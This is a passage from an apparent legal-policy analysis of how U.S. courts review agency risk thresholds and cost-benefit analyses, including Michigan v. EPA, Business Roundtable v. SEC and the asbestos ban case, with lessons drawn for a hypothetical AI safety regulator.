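The challengers objected that the EPA had not done a full analysis for a limit of 30, but had mostly interpolated from its figures for other levels. The D.C. Circuit thought their reading of the statute would lead to absurd results, because an agency that had studied a limit of 20 could not then adopt 20.1. The challengers also argued that raising the limit from 30 to 40 would save another $64.1 million, more than the $45.2 million saved by raising it from 20 to 30. But their comparison left out the additional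 cancers.

An agency also does not have to set all its limits at the same level of risk. In 1976 the EPA set more than 160 limits for another group of radioactive substances, intending each to carry a lifetime cancer risk of 5.6 in 100,000. Under its newer model, the risks differed from one substance to another. The risk was still below 1 in 10,000 for all but ten substances, and none of those ten was likely to turn up in drinking water. The court let the EPA keep the old limits because the statute left the agency the policy choice of whether to equalize the risks.

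The ozone and fine-particle limits from *Whitman* were harder to defend when they returned to the D.C. Circuit in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. E.P.A* (2002). ELR's *American Trucking Ass'n v. EPA* (2002) explains that the remaining question was whether the EPA had used its discretion reasonably. Companies argued that it had not, because it had no fixed criterion for how much harm was too much.

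The EPA's outside advisers had said that no bright line separated the ozone levels under consideration. The agency explained that it chose 0.08 parts per million instead of 0.07 because the effects below 0.08 were less certain and more likely to be temporary, 0.07 was closer to the levels that occur naturally, and none of the advisers had favored a limit below 0.08. For fine particles, it chose a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, slightly below the averages in cities where researchers had most clearly linked particles to illness and death.

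The court upheld both limits. FindLaw's *American Trucking Ass'ns, Inc. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2002) notes the importance of the stricter levels that the EPA had rejected. By explaining why it did not choose them, the agency showed that it had followed its instruction to set limits no stricter than necessary. The court also declined to settle disagreements among experts or to require agencies to obtain and publish the raw data behind every study they used. The ruling on raw data would help an AI agency that relied on confidential safety tests, but only if the agency could describe the tests well enough for others to criticize them.

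### When the number contradicts the science

An agency has much less freedom to choose a number when its own findings support a different one. In 1998 the EPA set a goal of zero for chloroform, which forms when suppliers disinfect water with chlorine. The goal did not bind suppliers directly, but the statute required enforceable limits to be as close to such goals as feasible. Water & Wastes Digest's *Court Overrules U.S. EPA's Standard Setting Procedure* reports that the EPA had by then concluded that chloroform posed no cancer risk below some threshold. Earlier that year it had proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion on that basis, but it went back to zero because it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board further.

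The D.C. Circuit set the goal aside in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000). The statute told the EPA to use the best science available when it acted, even though new evidence might always arrive later. In a notice after the ruling, the EPA acknowledged the court's finding that the agency had not used that science.

Three years later the same court upheld a goal of zero for uranium, on weaker evidence of harm, because the EPA still believed that uranium had no safe level. With chloroform, the EPA had accepted the evidence for a threshold and then set a goal that contradicted it. If it had instead said in 1998 that this evidence was too uncertain to rely on, and explained why, it might well have won.

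Sometimes the conflicting science comes from another body. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to set radiation standards for the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain that were "based upon and consistent with" the National Academy of Sciences' findings. The Academy reported in 1995 that there was "no scientific basis" for ending the assessment at 10,000 years. It said that people's exposure would probably peak long after that, perhaps after hundreds of thousands of years, and that scientists could make useful predictions about the site's geology for about a million years.

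The EPA nevertheless required the repository to meet its main limit, 15 millirem of radiation a year, for only 10,000 years. It argued that longer forecasts were too uncertain to regulate by, and that it had used 10,000 years for other waste. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the cutoff because the EPA could not reject a finding that Congress had told it to follow. The EPA's reasons might have been enough under a statute that let it choose the period. The court suggested that the case might have been different if the EPA had started from the time of peak exposure and then adjusted for policy reasons. In 2008 the EPA kept the 15 millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then up to a million years.

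The cutoff also shows that an agency must give reasons for more than the level of a limit. The 15-millirem limit would have given no protection when the danger was greatest, even though the number sounds strict. An AI agency that capped the probability of a catastrophe only during a model's first year on the market would need to explain why it ignored later years, when users might have found new ways around the safeguards.

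### Tests for an AI threshold

Suppose an agency limits to 1 in 100,000 the yearly probability that an AI model helps someone carry out an attack that kills more than 100 people. A court applying these cases would probably ask:

- **Do the data represent what the rule covers?** If testers report only the attacks that got past a model's safeguards, their figures resemble the complaint homes. The agency needs a count of failed attempts too, or an explanation of how it corrected for their absence.
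- **How far does the model extrapolate?** The agency might have records of 200 minor incidents a year and none that killed anyone. If 1 minor incident in 1 million would grow into a mass killing, the yearly probability is about 1 in 5,000. If 1 in 100 million would, it is about 1 in 500,000. Those two assumptions fall on opposite sides of the limit, so the agency must defend its choice between them.
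- **Has the agency answered its serious critics?** A company's rival model can be 3,000 times more optimistic and still lose, but the agency has to say what is wrong with it. It helps to show that correcting a disputed detail would not change the result.
- **Why this range?** The agency should explain why 1 in 10,000 would allow too much risk and why 1 in 1,000,000 would be stricter than the statute requires. It does not have to prove that 1 in 100,000 is better than 1 in 90,000.
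- **Does the limit agree with the agency's own findings?** If its scientists conclude that a type of model cannot help with such attacks, the agency cannot regulate that type as dangerous while it waits for another report, unless it explains why it doubts the conclusion.

An agency that bases a threshold on a proxy must also show that the proxy tracks the risk. The EPA's old radium rule used radium-226 as a proxy for radium-228, which suppliers had to test for only if their water contained more than 3 picocuries per liter of radium-226. But water can contain a lot of one and little of the other, and in 2000 the EPA required separate tests for each. A proxy has to work near the threshold the agency sets. In *Huntsman*, the EPA rejected the studies of smokers partly because their blood marker was a doubtful proxy at low exposures, even if it worked at high ones.

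An AI agency might use a model's score on a biology exam, or the computing power used in training, to decide which models need extra safeguards. Suppose it sets the cutoff at 60 percent on the exam, and in trials 18 of the 20 models above the cutoff gave novices substantial help with dangerous laboratory work, while only 1 of the 30 below it did. The agency could defend the cutoff against a company whose model scored 61, even though 60 and 61 mean almost the same thing. If new trials found that 15 of the 30 lower-scoring models gave the same help once users connected them to a search engine, the agency would have to change the cutoff or explain why it still served its purpose.

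## Whether costs must be considered: Michigan v. EPA

A court can accept an agency's estimate of a danger and still reject its decision to regulate because the agency ignored the cost. The EPA lost a case over mercury from power plants for this reason. The Supreme Court had held in *Whitman* that the EPA may not consider costs at all when it sets national air quality standards. That gave the agency some reason to think it could ignore costs for power plants too, but Congress had worded that part of the law differently.

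### The finding on power plants

In 1990 Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act's program for hazardous air pollutants, which covers more than 180 substances. In most industries the EPA must regulate any plant that emits more than a set tonnage. Congress treated power plants separately because it expected a new acid rain program to reduce their hazardous emissions anyway. It told the EPA to study the danger that would remain, and to regulate power plants only if the agency found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

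The EPA finished the study in 1998 and concluded that the acid rain program had not solved the problem. Power plants were the largest human source of mercury, which can harm children's development before birth. The agency found in 2000 that regulation was appropriate and necessary, and reaffirmed this in 2012 when it issued limits known as the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards. It called regulation appropriate because the emissions were dangerous and equipment could reduce them, and necessary because the Act's other requirements had not removed the danger. It considered cost irrelevant to the initial decision whether to regulate.

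The EPA did estimate the costs in a separate analysis, which a presidential order requires for major rules. Power plants would pay $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of cutting hazardous pollutants, as far as the agency could value them, were only $4 million to $6 million a year. But the plants would also emit less sulfur dioxide and fewer fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease. These indirect benefits, from cutting pollutants that the rule did not target, included 4,200 to 11,000 fewer early deaths and raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

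### The majority's reasons

Twenty-three states and several industry groups challenged the rule and lost in the D.C. Circuit, but won 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "appropriate" naturally includes every relevant factor, and that under *State Farm* an agency may not ignore an important aspect of the problem. He did not think it "even rational, never mind 'appropriate,'" to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits.

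Scalia used "cost" to mean any disadvantage, including harm to health. At oral argument the government conceded that, under the EPA's reading, the agency would still have called regulation appropriate even if the equipment for cleaning up emissions did more damage to people's health than the emissions did.

The EPA also read the statute selectively. It justified considering environmental effects by pointing to a nearby provision that ordered a study of mercury. Congress had required the same study to cover the cost of controls, but the EPA gave that requirement no weight.

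The agency's main defense was that it would consider costs later, when it decided how strict the limits should be. Scalia compared this to deciding to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price because the buyer will think about it when choosing the sound system. Once the EPA decides to regulate, it must impose minimum limits based on what the best-performing 12 percent of similar plants already achieve. It can weigh costs openly only when it considers setting limits stricter than that minimum.

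Supporters of the rule pointed out that its benefits far exceeded its costs once indirect benefits were included. Under *Chenery*, the Court could not uphold the finding on that basis, because the EPA had said that its cost analysis played no role in the finding. The justices therefore did not decide whether the agency could have counted indirect benefits. They held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate, but they let it choose how and did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis with a dollar value for every effect.

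### Kagan's reply

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the rule would have been unreasonable if the EPA had never considered costs. She thought the agency had considered them at every stage after the first, as it had promised to do in 2000. It compared plants only with others of similar fuel and design, and set easier limits for places such as Hawaii, where plants had little choice of fuel. It let companies average emissions across the units at a site. It also rejected stricter limits for almost all plants as too expensive.

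Kagan argued that even the minimum limits reflected cost, since profit-seeking companies had already met them and stayed in business. Scalia answered that other laws might have forced those companies to clean up regardless of the expense. He added that the EPA had not made Kagan's argument.

The dissenters also thought it impossible to estimate the cost of limits that the agency had not yet designed. That argument defends the 2000 finding well, but it is weaker for 2012, when the EPA reaffirmed the finding in the same rule that set the limits and already had the $9.6 billion estimate. A few paragraphs explaining why the benefits justified that cost might have satisfied the majority, or at least forced it to decide whether indirect benefits count.

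### When Congress forbids costs or says nothing

The word "appropriate" does not always require an agency to consider costs. In 2024 the EPA tightened its national standard for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9. The Clean Air Act provides for revising these standards "as may be appropriate", and challengers argued that *Michigan* therefore required the EPA to weigh costs before deciding to revise one. They conceded that the EPA could not weigh costs when choosing the new level.

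After the change of president, the EPA switched sides and asked the court to cancel the rule the agency had issued. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected the request and upheld the standard without dissent. Judge Douglas Ginsburg explained that Congress had tied "appropriate" in this provision to another provision that concerns only public health. Considering costs at the first stage would have had the same forbidden effect as considering them at the second. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the ruling as an example of a court refusing to let the government change a rule without a valid administrative procedure. Kentucky's Attorney General and 24 other states have asked the Supreme Court, in a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, to decide whether the EPA may consider costs before making an early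 revision like this one.

Some statutes do not mention costs. In *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper* (2009), environmental groups challenged the EPA for weighing costs against benefits when it regulated power plants' cooling-water intake structures, which kill fish. The Clean Water Act requires these structures to use the "best technology available" for minimizing environmental harm. The Supreme Court sided with the EPA. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Holds Unlawful EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2015), the Court took Congress's silence to mean the agency could choose whether to consider costs.

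Crowell & Moring call *Michigan* the first case in which the Court required an agency to consider costs when Congress was silent. Scalia wrote the opinions in both *Michigan* and *Entergy* but did not explain how they fit together. They are easier to reconcile than they look, because in *Entergy* the EPA had considered costs and its opponents argued that it could not, so the Court did not have to decide whether an agency could lawfully ignore them.

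### Is there a general duty?

Some scholars, including Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, go further than the holding in *Michigan*. They argue that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores costs, unless Congress has forbidden it to consider them. On this view, the duty to consider costs comes from the ban on arbitrary decisions, so it applies even where Congress has not used a word like "appropriate".

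The best support for this argument is in Kagan's dissent. She wrote that, unless Congress indicates otherwise, an agency "must take costs into account in some manner" before imposing significant burdens. She cited Justice Lewis Powell's separate opinion in the 1980 Benzene case. Scalia likewise wrote that reasonable regulation ordinarily requires attention to both advantages and disadvantages. So all nine justices accepted something close to a general duty to consider costs, but they disagreed about when the EPA had to do so.

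The duty to consider costs also has a practical justification. Money that companies spend on a trivial danger is not available for a serious one, and an agency that never looks at costs cannot tell which kind it is regulating.

But the majority based its decision on the phrase "appropriate and necessary" and the provisions around it, and Scalia acknowledged that the phrase would not include cost in every setting. A lower court could therefore treat his broader remarks as background. The exception for statutes that forbid considering costs is also large, because Congress does not have to forbid it explicitly. In *Whitman*, an instruction to protect public health was enough. A court might well conclude that an AI agency could not consider costs if Congress told it to "protect the public from catastrophe with an adequate margin of safety", but the agency would probably have to consider them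 if told to adopt "appropriate" safeguards.

The EPA lost in *Michigan* even though the Court was still applying *Chevron* deference. Judges now interpret such statutory terms for themselves, so an agency that is unsure whether it may consider costs could explain why safety alone justifies its limit, and then explain separately why it would reach the same result after weighing costs.

The general duty to consider costs, where it exists, is not demanding. An agency need not show that benefits exceed costs, and it has considerable freedom in deciding which benefits to count. The later history of the mercury rule shows how much that choice can matter.

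### Four findings about the same plants

The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back to the EPA in December 2015 but left it in force. The agency then changed its position each time the White House changed parties. This table draws on a timeline from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP) and on the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits*.

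| Year | Was regulation appropriate and necessary? | Treatment of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Yes, without considering cost | The EPA estimated indirect benefits but did not rely on them |
| 2016 | Yes, after considering cost | It cited the rule's very large health benefits |
| 2020 | No | It compared costs mainly with direct benefits |
| 2023 | Yes | It relied partly on indirect benefits |

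The 2012 estimates can support either answer. If the agency leaves out the indirect benefits, the rule's costs exceed its benefits by more than $9.5 billion a year. If the agency includes them, the benefits exceed the costs by at least $27 billion a year.

Indirect benefits should arguably count because preventing a fatal heart attack by cutting a plant's particle emissions is as real a benefit as protecting someone from mercury. And if "any disadvantage" of a rule is a cost, as Scalia wrote, it would be odd to leave out some of the advantages. The objection is that Congress gave the EPA other powers over fine particles, with their own conditions. An agency that justifies a mercury rule almost entirely by its effect on particles may be using the mercury program to avoid those conditions. This is a serious objection to choosing a rule for its indirect benefits, but a weaker reason to ignore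 them.

Courts have never settled the matter. Opponents sued within hours of the 2016 finding, but the D.C. Circuit suspended the case in 2017 at the EPA's request. In 2021 it also suspended challenges to the 2020 finding, and nobody challenged the 2023 finding.

The power companies had paid for much of the equipment by the time they won in the Supreme Court. Many had installed controls or closed plants to meet a deadline in April 2015, two months before the decision. In 2018 their trade groups asked the EPA to keep the limits because all the covered plants had already complied. The agency kept them in 2020 but withdrew the finding they were based on.

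### The 2026 repeal

In May 2024 the EPA tightened the rule by lowering the limit on particles from coal plants, which serves as a proxy limit for toxic metals such as arsenic and lead, and by requiring continuous monitoring. It also set a stricter mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. In February 2026 the agency repealed these changes, effective April 27, and restored the 2012 limits. It did not repeal the 2023 finding that regulation is appropriate and necessary.

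*Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran 2026) compares the EPA's 2024 and 2026 cost-benefit analyses, both for 2028 to 2037. In 2024 the EPA expected compliance to cost $790 million. It valued the health benefits of less fine-particle and ozone pollution at $260 million and the climate benefits at $130 million. In 2026 it put the savings from repeal at $670 million and gave no dollar value for any harm to health or the climate. It did report that power plants would emit 1,531 more pounds of mercury in 2035, and that mercury emissions would be 23 percent higher.

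This time, the limits cost more than their monetized benefits even when indirect benefits were counted. In 2024 the EPA valued those benefits at $390 million, about half the cost, and defended the stricter limits by pointing to better control technology and to benefits it could not express in dollars. The new leaders could have kept the $260 million in their analysis and still argued that the limits cost too much. Leaving it out gave their opponents another argument.

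The EPA cited *Michigan* to support considering costs in the repeal. It also reasoned that controls had to be cheap to be "necessary", since the highest cancer risk from the metals was only 0.3 in a million. But under Scalia's broad definition, the extra illness from a repeal is a cost too. The EPA can answer that it acknowledged the harm in words, and that *Michigan* does not require it to put a dollar value on everything. Its opponents can reply that the agency had put a dollar value on the same kind of harm two years earlier. Under *Fox*, the EPA must then explain what has changed.

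Hart-Curran reports that the agency cited uncertainty as its explanation. Greenberg Traurig describes a different explanation, that benefits outside the statute's target should not drive the analysis. The difference matters under the *Chenery* rule. Uncertainty alone looks like a poor reason for leaving out a number. If the extra illness might cost from $150 million to $400 million, the agency could publish that range, since readers can easily take a missing figure to mean zero.

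The change extends beyond mercury. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January that the EPA was abandoning its longstanding practice of assigning a dollar value to health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. A rule on nitrogen oxides issued that month omitted those values. Both environmental groups and the oil and gas industry have challenged the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026).

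Nonprofit groups sued over the mercury repeal on March 30. The next day, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Challenging Rollback of Limits on Dangerous Emissions* (2026) announced a second suit by 21 states and local governments. The D.C. Circuit combined the two cases, but the parties had filed no significant arguments on the merits by June. The court's decision could finally answer whether an agency may leave indirect benefits out of its cost-benefit analysis.

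### Considering costs twice

An AI agency could face the same two stages as the EPA. Congress might tell it to decide first whether regulating the most capable models is appropriate and, if so, to cap the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The agency should consider costs in both decisions. It won't have chosen a cap when it makes the first one, but it can estimate the costs of a few possible caps.

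For example, the agency might expect a loose cap to require $300 million a year in extra testing. A strict cap might delay most new models by six months, costing developers and their customers, including medical researchers, $8 billion a year. If the agency thinks only the loose cap is worth its cost, it can say in its first finding that regulation is appropriate because an affordable option exists. It can refine these rough estimates when it later picks a level. It should state in both decisions that it relied on the estimates, since the EPA had a favorable analysis in 2012 but could not use it to defend its finding, having not relied on it when making that finding.

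An AI rule could have indirect benefits too, because safeguards that stop a model from helping with a mass attack might also stop ordinary fraud and hacking. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion a year and prevent $1.5 billion in ordinary crime, while the value of preventing a catastrophe is disputed. The rule's benefits exceed its costs if the reduction in crime counts. But if Congress wrote the statute only to prevent catastrophes, companies will argue that this reduction doesn't count. The agency should report the two benefits separately and say whether it would adopt the rule to prevent catastrophes alone. If it would not, the rule's legality could depend on the question about indirect benefits that the Supreme Court left open in 2015.

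## How closely courts check a cost-benefit analysis: Business Roundtable v. SEC

*Michigan v. EPA* left agencies free to choose how they consider costs. But once an agency publishes a cost-benefit analysis, its opponents can attack every figure in it. In the leading example, *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule on corporate elections because it found the economic analysis inadequate. The rule came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets and the companies listed on them. Challengers have since cited the decision against rules on derivatives, share buybacks and short selling.

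### The proxy access rule

Shareholders elect a company's directors. Usually the sitting directors nominate one candidate for each seat, and the company sends every shareholder proxy materials, which include a voting card and information about those candidates. A shareholder who wants someone else elected has to run a proxy contest, which means preparing separate materials and campaigning for votes.

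In August 2010 the SEC voted three to two to let some shareholders list their board candidates in a company's own materials. A shareholder or group had to have held at least 3 percent of the company's votes for at least three years, and could not be seeking control of it. The company had to list one such candidate or enough to fill a quarter of the board, whichever was greater. The SEC expected the rule to save these shareholders printing and postage, and to improve board and company performance. It acknowledged that some companies would spend money opposing the candidates and that contests might distract managers, but concluded that the benefits justified the costs.

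The Business Roundtable and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged the rule. The SEC's statutes require it to consider whether a rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation", the last meaning companies' ability to raise money. The D.C. Circuit had already interpreted this as a duty to work out a rule's economic effects as best the SEC can, and had ruled in 2005 and 2010 that the agency had not met it. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous panel that the SEC had failed "once again" to meet this duty.

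### What the court found wrong

The SEC had not estimated what companies would spend to defeat outside candidates. The Chamber had told it that recent proxy contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. The SEC answered that the cost might be lower because directors' legal duties might stop them from spending company money on a contest, and because few shareholders would meet the 3 percent and three-year requirements.

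Ginsburg called the prediction about directors "mere speculation" because the SEC had no evidence that boards ever hold back in this way. A committee of the American Bar Association had told the agency that directors would have a duty to oppose a candidate they thought less suitable. The ownership requirements might reduce the number of contests but not the cost of each one. The SEC could have estimated that cost from past contests, and it never claimed that it couldn't.

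The SEC also attributed any distraction of managers to shareholders' existing right under state law to nominate directors, not to its rule. But it did not discount the rule's benefits in the same way. The court called the SEC's reasoning about costs illogical, because a rule's cost is whatever cost it adds. If a company would face one contest in ten years without the rule and three with it, the rule's cost is that of the two extra contests.

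The SEC was inconsistent about how often shareholders would use the rule. It first predicted that 269 companies a year would receive nominations, then cut the estimate to 51 after lengthening the required holding period from one year to three. The court accepted the lower figure. But the SEC assumed rare use when it discussed campaign costs, while for the savings on printing and postage it cited comments predicting heavy use, including a survey in which about 15 percent of listed companies expected a nomination.

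This mistake can make a harmful rule look beneficial. Suppose each contest brings shareholders $3 million in benefits and costs the company $4 million. An agency that counts the benefits of 300 contests but the costs of only 50 will report a gain of $700 million, although each contest produces a net loss of $1 million. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it assumed a risk limit would affect 40 models a year when counting the attacks prevented, but only 5 when counting the cost of delays.

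The SEC had also not estimated how many of the new contests would replace traditional ones. Ginsburg wrote that without that figure, the agency could not know whether the rule would produce enough additional contests to be worthwhile.

The court also faulted the SEC's analysis of union and government pension funds, which commenters expected to use the rule more than other investors. A fund might threaten to nominate a director unless the company gave unionized employees better benefits. Even if the nominee had little chance of winning, the company might give in or pay for a campaign against them. The SEC replied that only long-term shareholders could use the rule, and that disclosure would alert other shareholders to a fund's motives. The court thought this reply failed to address the problem, since a fund can hold shares for years and still care more about jobs than about the share price.

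The SEC acknowledged that evidence was mixed on whether the rule would improve companies' performance. One study submitted by a commenter found that companies did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers in the two years after dissidents won board seats. The SEC discounted this and similar studies because of their methods, scope or later research that cast doubt on them. It relied on two others, one of which it admitted was hard to interpret. The court called both "relatively unpersuasive" and held that they did not support the SEC's conclusion.

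The court found further problems with applying the rule to mutual funds, which often share one board across a family of funds. A director elected to the board of a single fund could force the family to hold separate meetings. The SEC pointed out that this would happen only if shareholders elected such a candidate. Ginsburg called that "an unutterably mindless reason" because it amounted to saying that the rule would cost nothing if nobody used it successfully.

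The court vacated the rule. The SEC had also changed a different rule to let shareholders propose a nomination procedure at their own company, and the business groups did not challenge that change.

### Did the court ask too much?

Mongone, in an article also called *Business Roundtable*, described the opinion as scathing and saw in it a new level of judicial scrutiny. Critics mainly object that the court demanded proof no agency could supply, because nobody can measure the effects of a rule that has never been in force, and that the judges weighed the evidence themselves. One question was whether past proxy contests could predict the effects of a new kind of nomination. Justice White had urged restraint on that sort of question in *State Farm*, and the D.C. Circuit said little about why it found the SEC's studies unpersuasive.

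The court's defenders reply that Congress had required the SEC to consider economic effects, and that accepting any analysis, however careless, would make that duty meaningless. The SEC could have fixed several of the faults without new research. It had the Chamber's figures for the cost of a contest and could have published a range. It could also have assumed the same number of contests when estimating costs as when estimating benefits.

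The defense is convincing for those faults, but the critics are right about the studies. The SEC had explained why it preferred some studies to others, and an agency with mixed evidence has to give some studies more weight. That part of the SEC's analysis might have survived under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Prometheus*, which accepted a prediction based on very little data.

The SEC might have done better to claim less. Its stated goal was to make proxy voting work as much as possible like voting in person at a meeting. It could have defended that goal even if companies' performance stayed the same, but it also relied on a prediction that performance would improve.

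*The Long Road Back* (2012) argues that the rule was clearly flawed, but that inadequate cost-benefit analysis was probably not the reason. On this view, the SEC's later procedural changes, which focused on economic analysis, missed the real weaknesses in how it made decisions. In *Swaps Provisions of Dodd-Frank Act*, Berkovitz recalls that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), where he was general counsel, also significantly upgraded its cost-benefit work, partly because of the SEC's losses.

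### Asbestos and the price of a life saved

Before *Business Roundtable*, the Fifth Circuit had examined an agency's arithmetic just as closely in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The court accepted that asbestos causes cancer but set the ban aside.

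The EPA had acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which at the time required it to choose the "least burdensome" way of protecting people adequately. Congress had also prescribed the substantial evidence test, which the Fifth Circuit treated as stricter than arbitrary and capricious review. The EPA therefore had a harder task than the SEC did twenty years later.

On average, the ban would have cost about $2 million to $4 million for each life saved. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives, at a relatively low cost for each. But the court also looked at the other products separately, using the EPA's own figures:

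| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Total cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207 million to $263 million | $6 million to $8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4 million to $5 million | $7 million to $8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46 million to $181 million | $14 million to $54 million |
| Pipe | About 3 | $128 million to $227 million | $43 million to $76 million |
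| Shingles | 0.32 | $23 million to $34 million | $72 million to $106 million |

Judge Jerry Smith wrote that it was not the court's job to decide how much to spend on preventing an asbestos death. But he wrote that the EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review was "meaningless". The court did not set a maximum cost per life, but after this opinion an agency would have little hope of defending $70 million.

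The EPA counted only lives saved by the year 2000. It called later ones "unquantified benefits" and used them to justify the high cost of measures such as the ban on pipe. Smith objected that a worker who was 20 when the ban was issued would still be at risk more than 30 years after the count stopped. Unquantified benefits can decide a close case, he wrote, but an agency may not create them by ending its calculation early. The EPA probably weakened its own case, since a longer period would have let it count more lives.

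Analysts usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the further off they are. At 3 percent a year, $100 due in ten years counts as about $74 today. The EPA had presented one set of figures that discounted only costs and another that discounted both costs and lives saved, which reduced the lives saved from 202 to 148. The court used the second set so that it would treat costs and benefits the same way. If only costs are discounted, an agency can make almost any rule look better by postponing it.

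The court also held that the EPA was wrong to discount from the date when a worker breathed in asbestos, because asbestos diseases often appear decades later. If the ban prevented an exposure ten years from now that would have killed someone 30 years after that, the EPA's method would count 0.74 of a life saved, while discounting from the date of death would count 0.31.

The EPA had compared a complete ban with no further regulation. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or at what cost. The Fifth Circuit thought the EPA should have started with the least burdensome option and worked upward. This requirement came from wording in the Act that Congress removed in 2016.

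The EPA had declined to weigh the dangers of asbestos substitutes. An engineering study it had commissioned warned that the available substitutes might not make safe replacement brakes for cars designed to use asbestos. Plastic pipe, another substitute, contains vinyl chloride, which the EPA was itself regulating as a cause of cancer. The court reasoned that "a death is a death" whichever product causes it, so the EPA had to compare the risks once opponents had produced credible evidence that substitutes were dangerous. The agency did not have to seek out and test every substitute.

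This was the court's best argument. The court was otherwise inclined to uphold the ban on brakes, but brake failures might have killed more people than the ban saved. An AI agency could face a similar objection if a strict limit on American models led customers to use foreign ones with weaker safeguards. The agency would not have to investigate every foreign model, but it should respond to credible evidence that many users would switch.

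The EPA also conceded that it had overestimated how long workers were exposed when they handled asbestos pipe, but argued that this did not matter because another assumption was too low. The court refused to let it defend one figure by adjusting an unrelated one. The Supreme Court had been more lenient about offsetting assumptions in *Baltimore Gas*, but in that case the disputed estimate had played only a small part in licensing decisions and the agency had explained its choices in advance.

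According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA never again tried to use the original Act to ban a chemical already on the market. Officials and environmental groups argued for decades about whether the statute or the agency was to blame. The court had left the EPA free to try again and upheld several of the agency's scientific judgments, such as treating all types of asbestos as similarly dangerous.

### The D.C. Circuit draws back

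Two years after *Business Roundtable*, the D.C. Circuit upheld a financial rule in *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013). Two of the three judges had also sat in the earlier case, and Eugene Scalia argued for the challengers in both.

Since 2003 the CFTC had exempted mutual funds from most of its rules on trading derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the agency required funds that traded heavily in derivatives to register and supply data. A fund could stay exempt if, for example, it committed no more than 5 percent of its portfolio's value to trades that were not hedges against other risks. The CFTC's statute required it to "consider the costs and benefits" of its rules in light of five factors, including protection of the public.

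The challengers argued that the CFTC had not quantified how much the data would help prevent future crises. Judge David Sentelle replied that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." He wrote that if Congress wants a rigorous quantitative analysis, it says so in the statute. The challengers also complained that the CFTC lacked market data. Sentelle called this a catch-22, because they were using the lack of data to attack a rule designed to collect it.

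The challengers' best precedent was the mutual fund part of *Business Roundtable*, in which the SEC had failed to explain why funds needed a new rule on top of existing protections. They argued that the CFTC had likewise ignored the SEC's regulation of funds. But the CFTC had described that regulation, quoted the SEC's admission that it lacked a comprehensive approach to derivatives, and explained what the CFTC rule would add.

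The two decisions are fairly consistent. The SEC could have estimated the cost of a proxy contest from figures it already had, but no one had data on how much a registration form reduces the chance of a financial crisis. An AI agency would face both situations. It could ask developers what a month of testing costs, so it would need a good reason to omit that figure. It would have a much better reason for not giving a precise value to the catastrophe its testing might prevent.

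The court also upheld the 5 percent threshold. Sentelle wrote that an agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air", but when it has to set a threshold, its choice need only reflect informed judgment. The CFTC had explained that even 5 percent of a very large fund could make it a major participant in the futures market. The same would be true of 4 or 6 percent, but the court accepted this explanation, as it had accepted the EPA's for its uranium limit.

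### Share buybacks

The Fifth Circuit has stayed stricter in practice. In May 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose daily figures each quarter on purchases of their own shares and explain why they made them. The SEC thought investors could not easily tell whether a company was buying because it thought its shares were cheap or because a higher share price would trigger a bonus for its executives. It said it had quantified the rule's effects "wherever possible" but that many could not be quantified, and it asked commenters for data.

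The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups suggested three ways to fill the gaps:

- use existing databases on executive pay to see how often bonuses depend on earnings per share, and how this relates to buybacks;
- repeat a British study with American data to count the buybacks that triggered a bonus executives would otherwise have missed;
- compare share trading in countries that require disclosure at different intervals.

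In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit ruled against the SEC. Judge Smith, who had written the asbestos opinion 32 years earlier, agreed with the SEC that its statutes do not generally require a quantitative analysis, because Congress told it only to "consider" economic effects. He read *Business Roundtable* narrowly, as a case in which the SEC had offered nothing better than speculation. But the SEC had justified its approach to buybacks by saying that it could not measure certain effects, and it admitted that it had not considered any of the suggestions for measuring them. Smith ruled that it could not rely on that justification while ignoring the suggestions.

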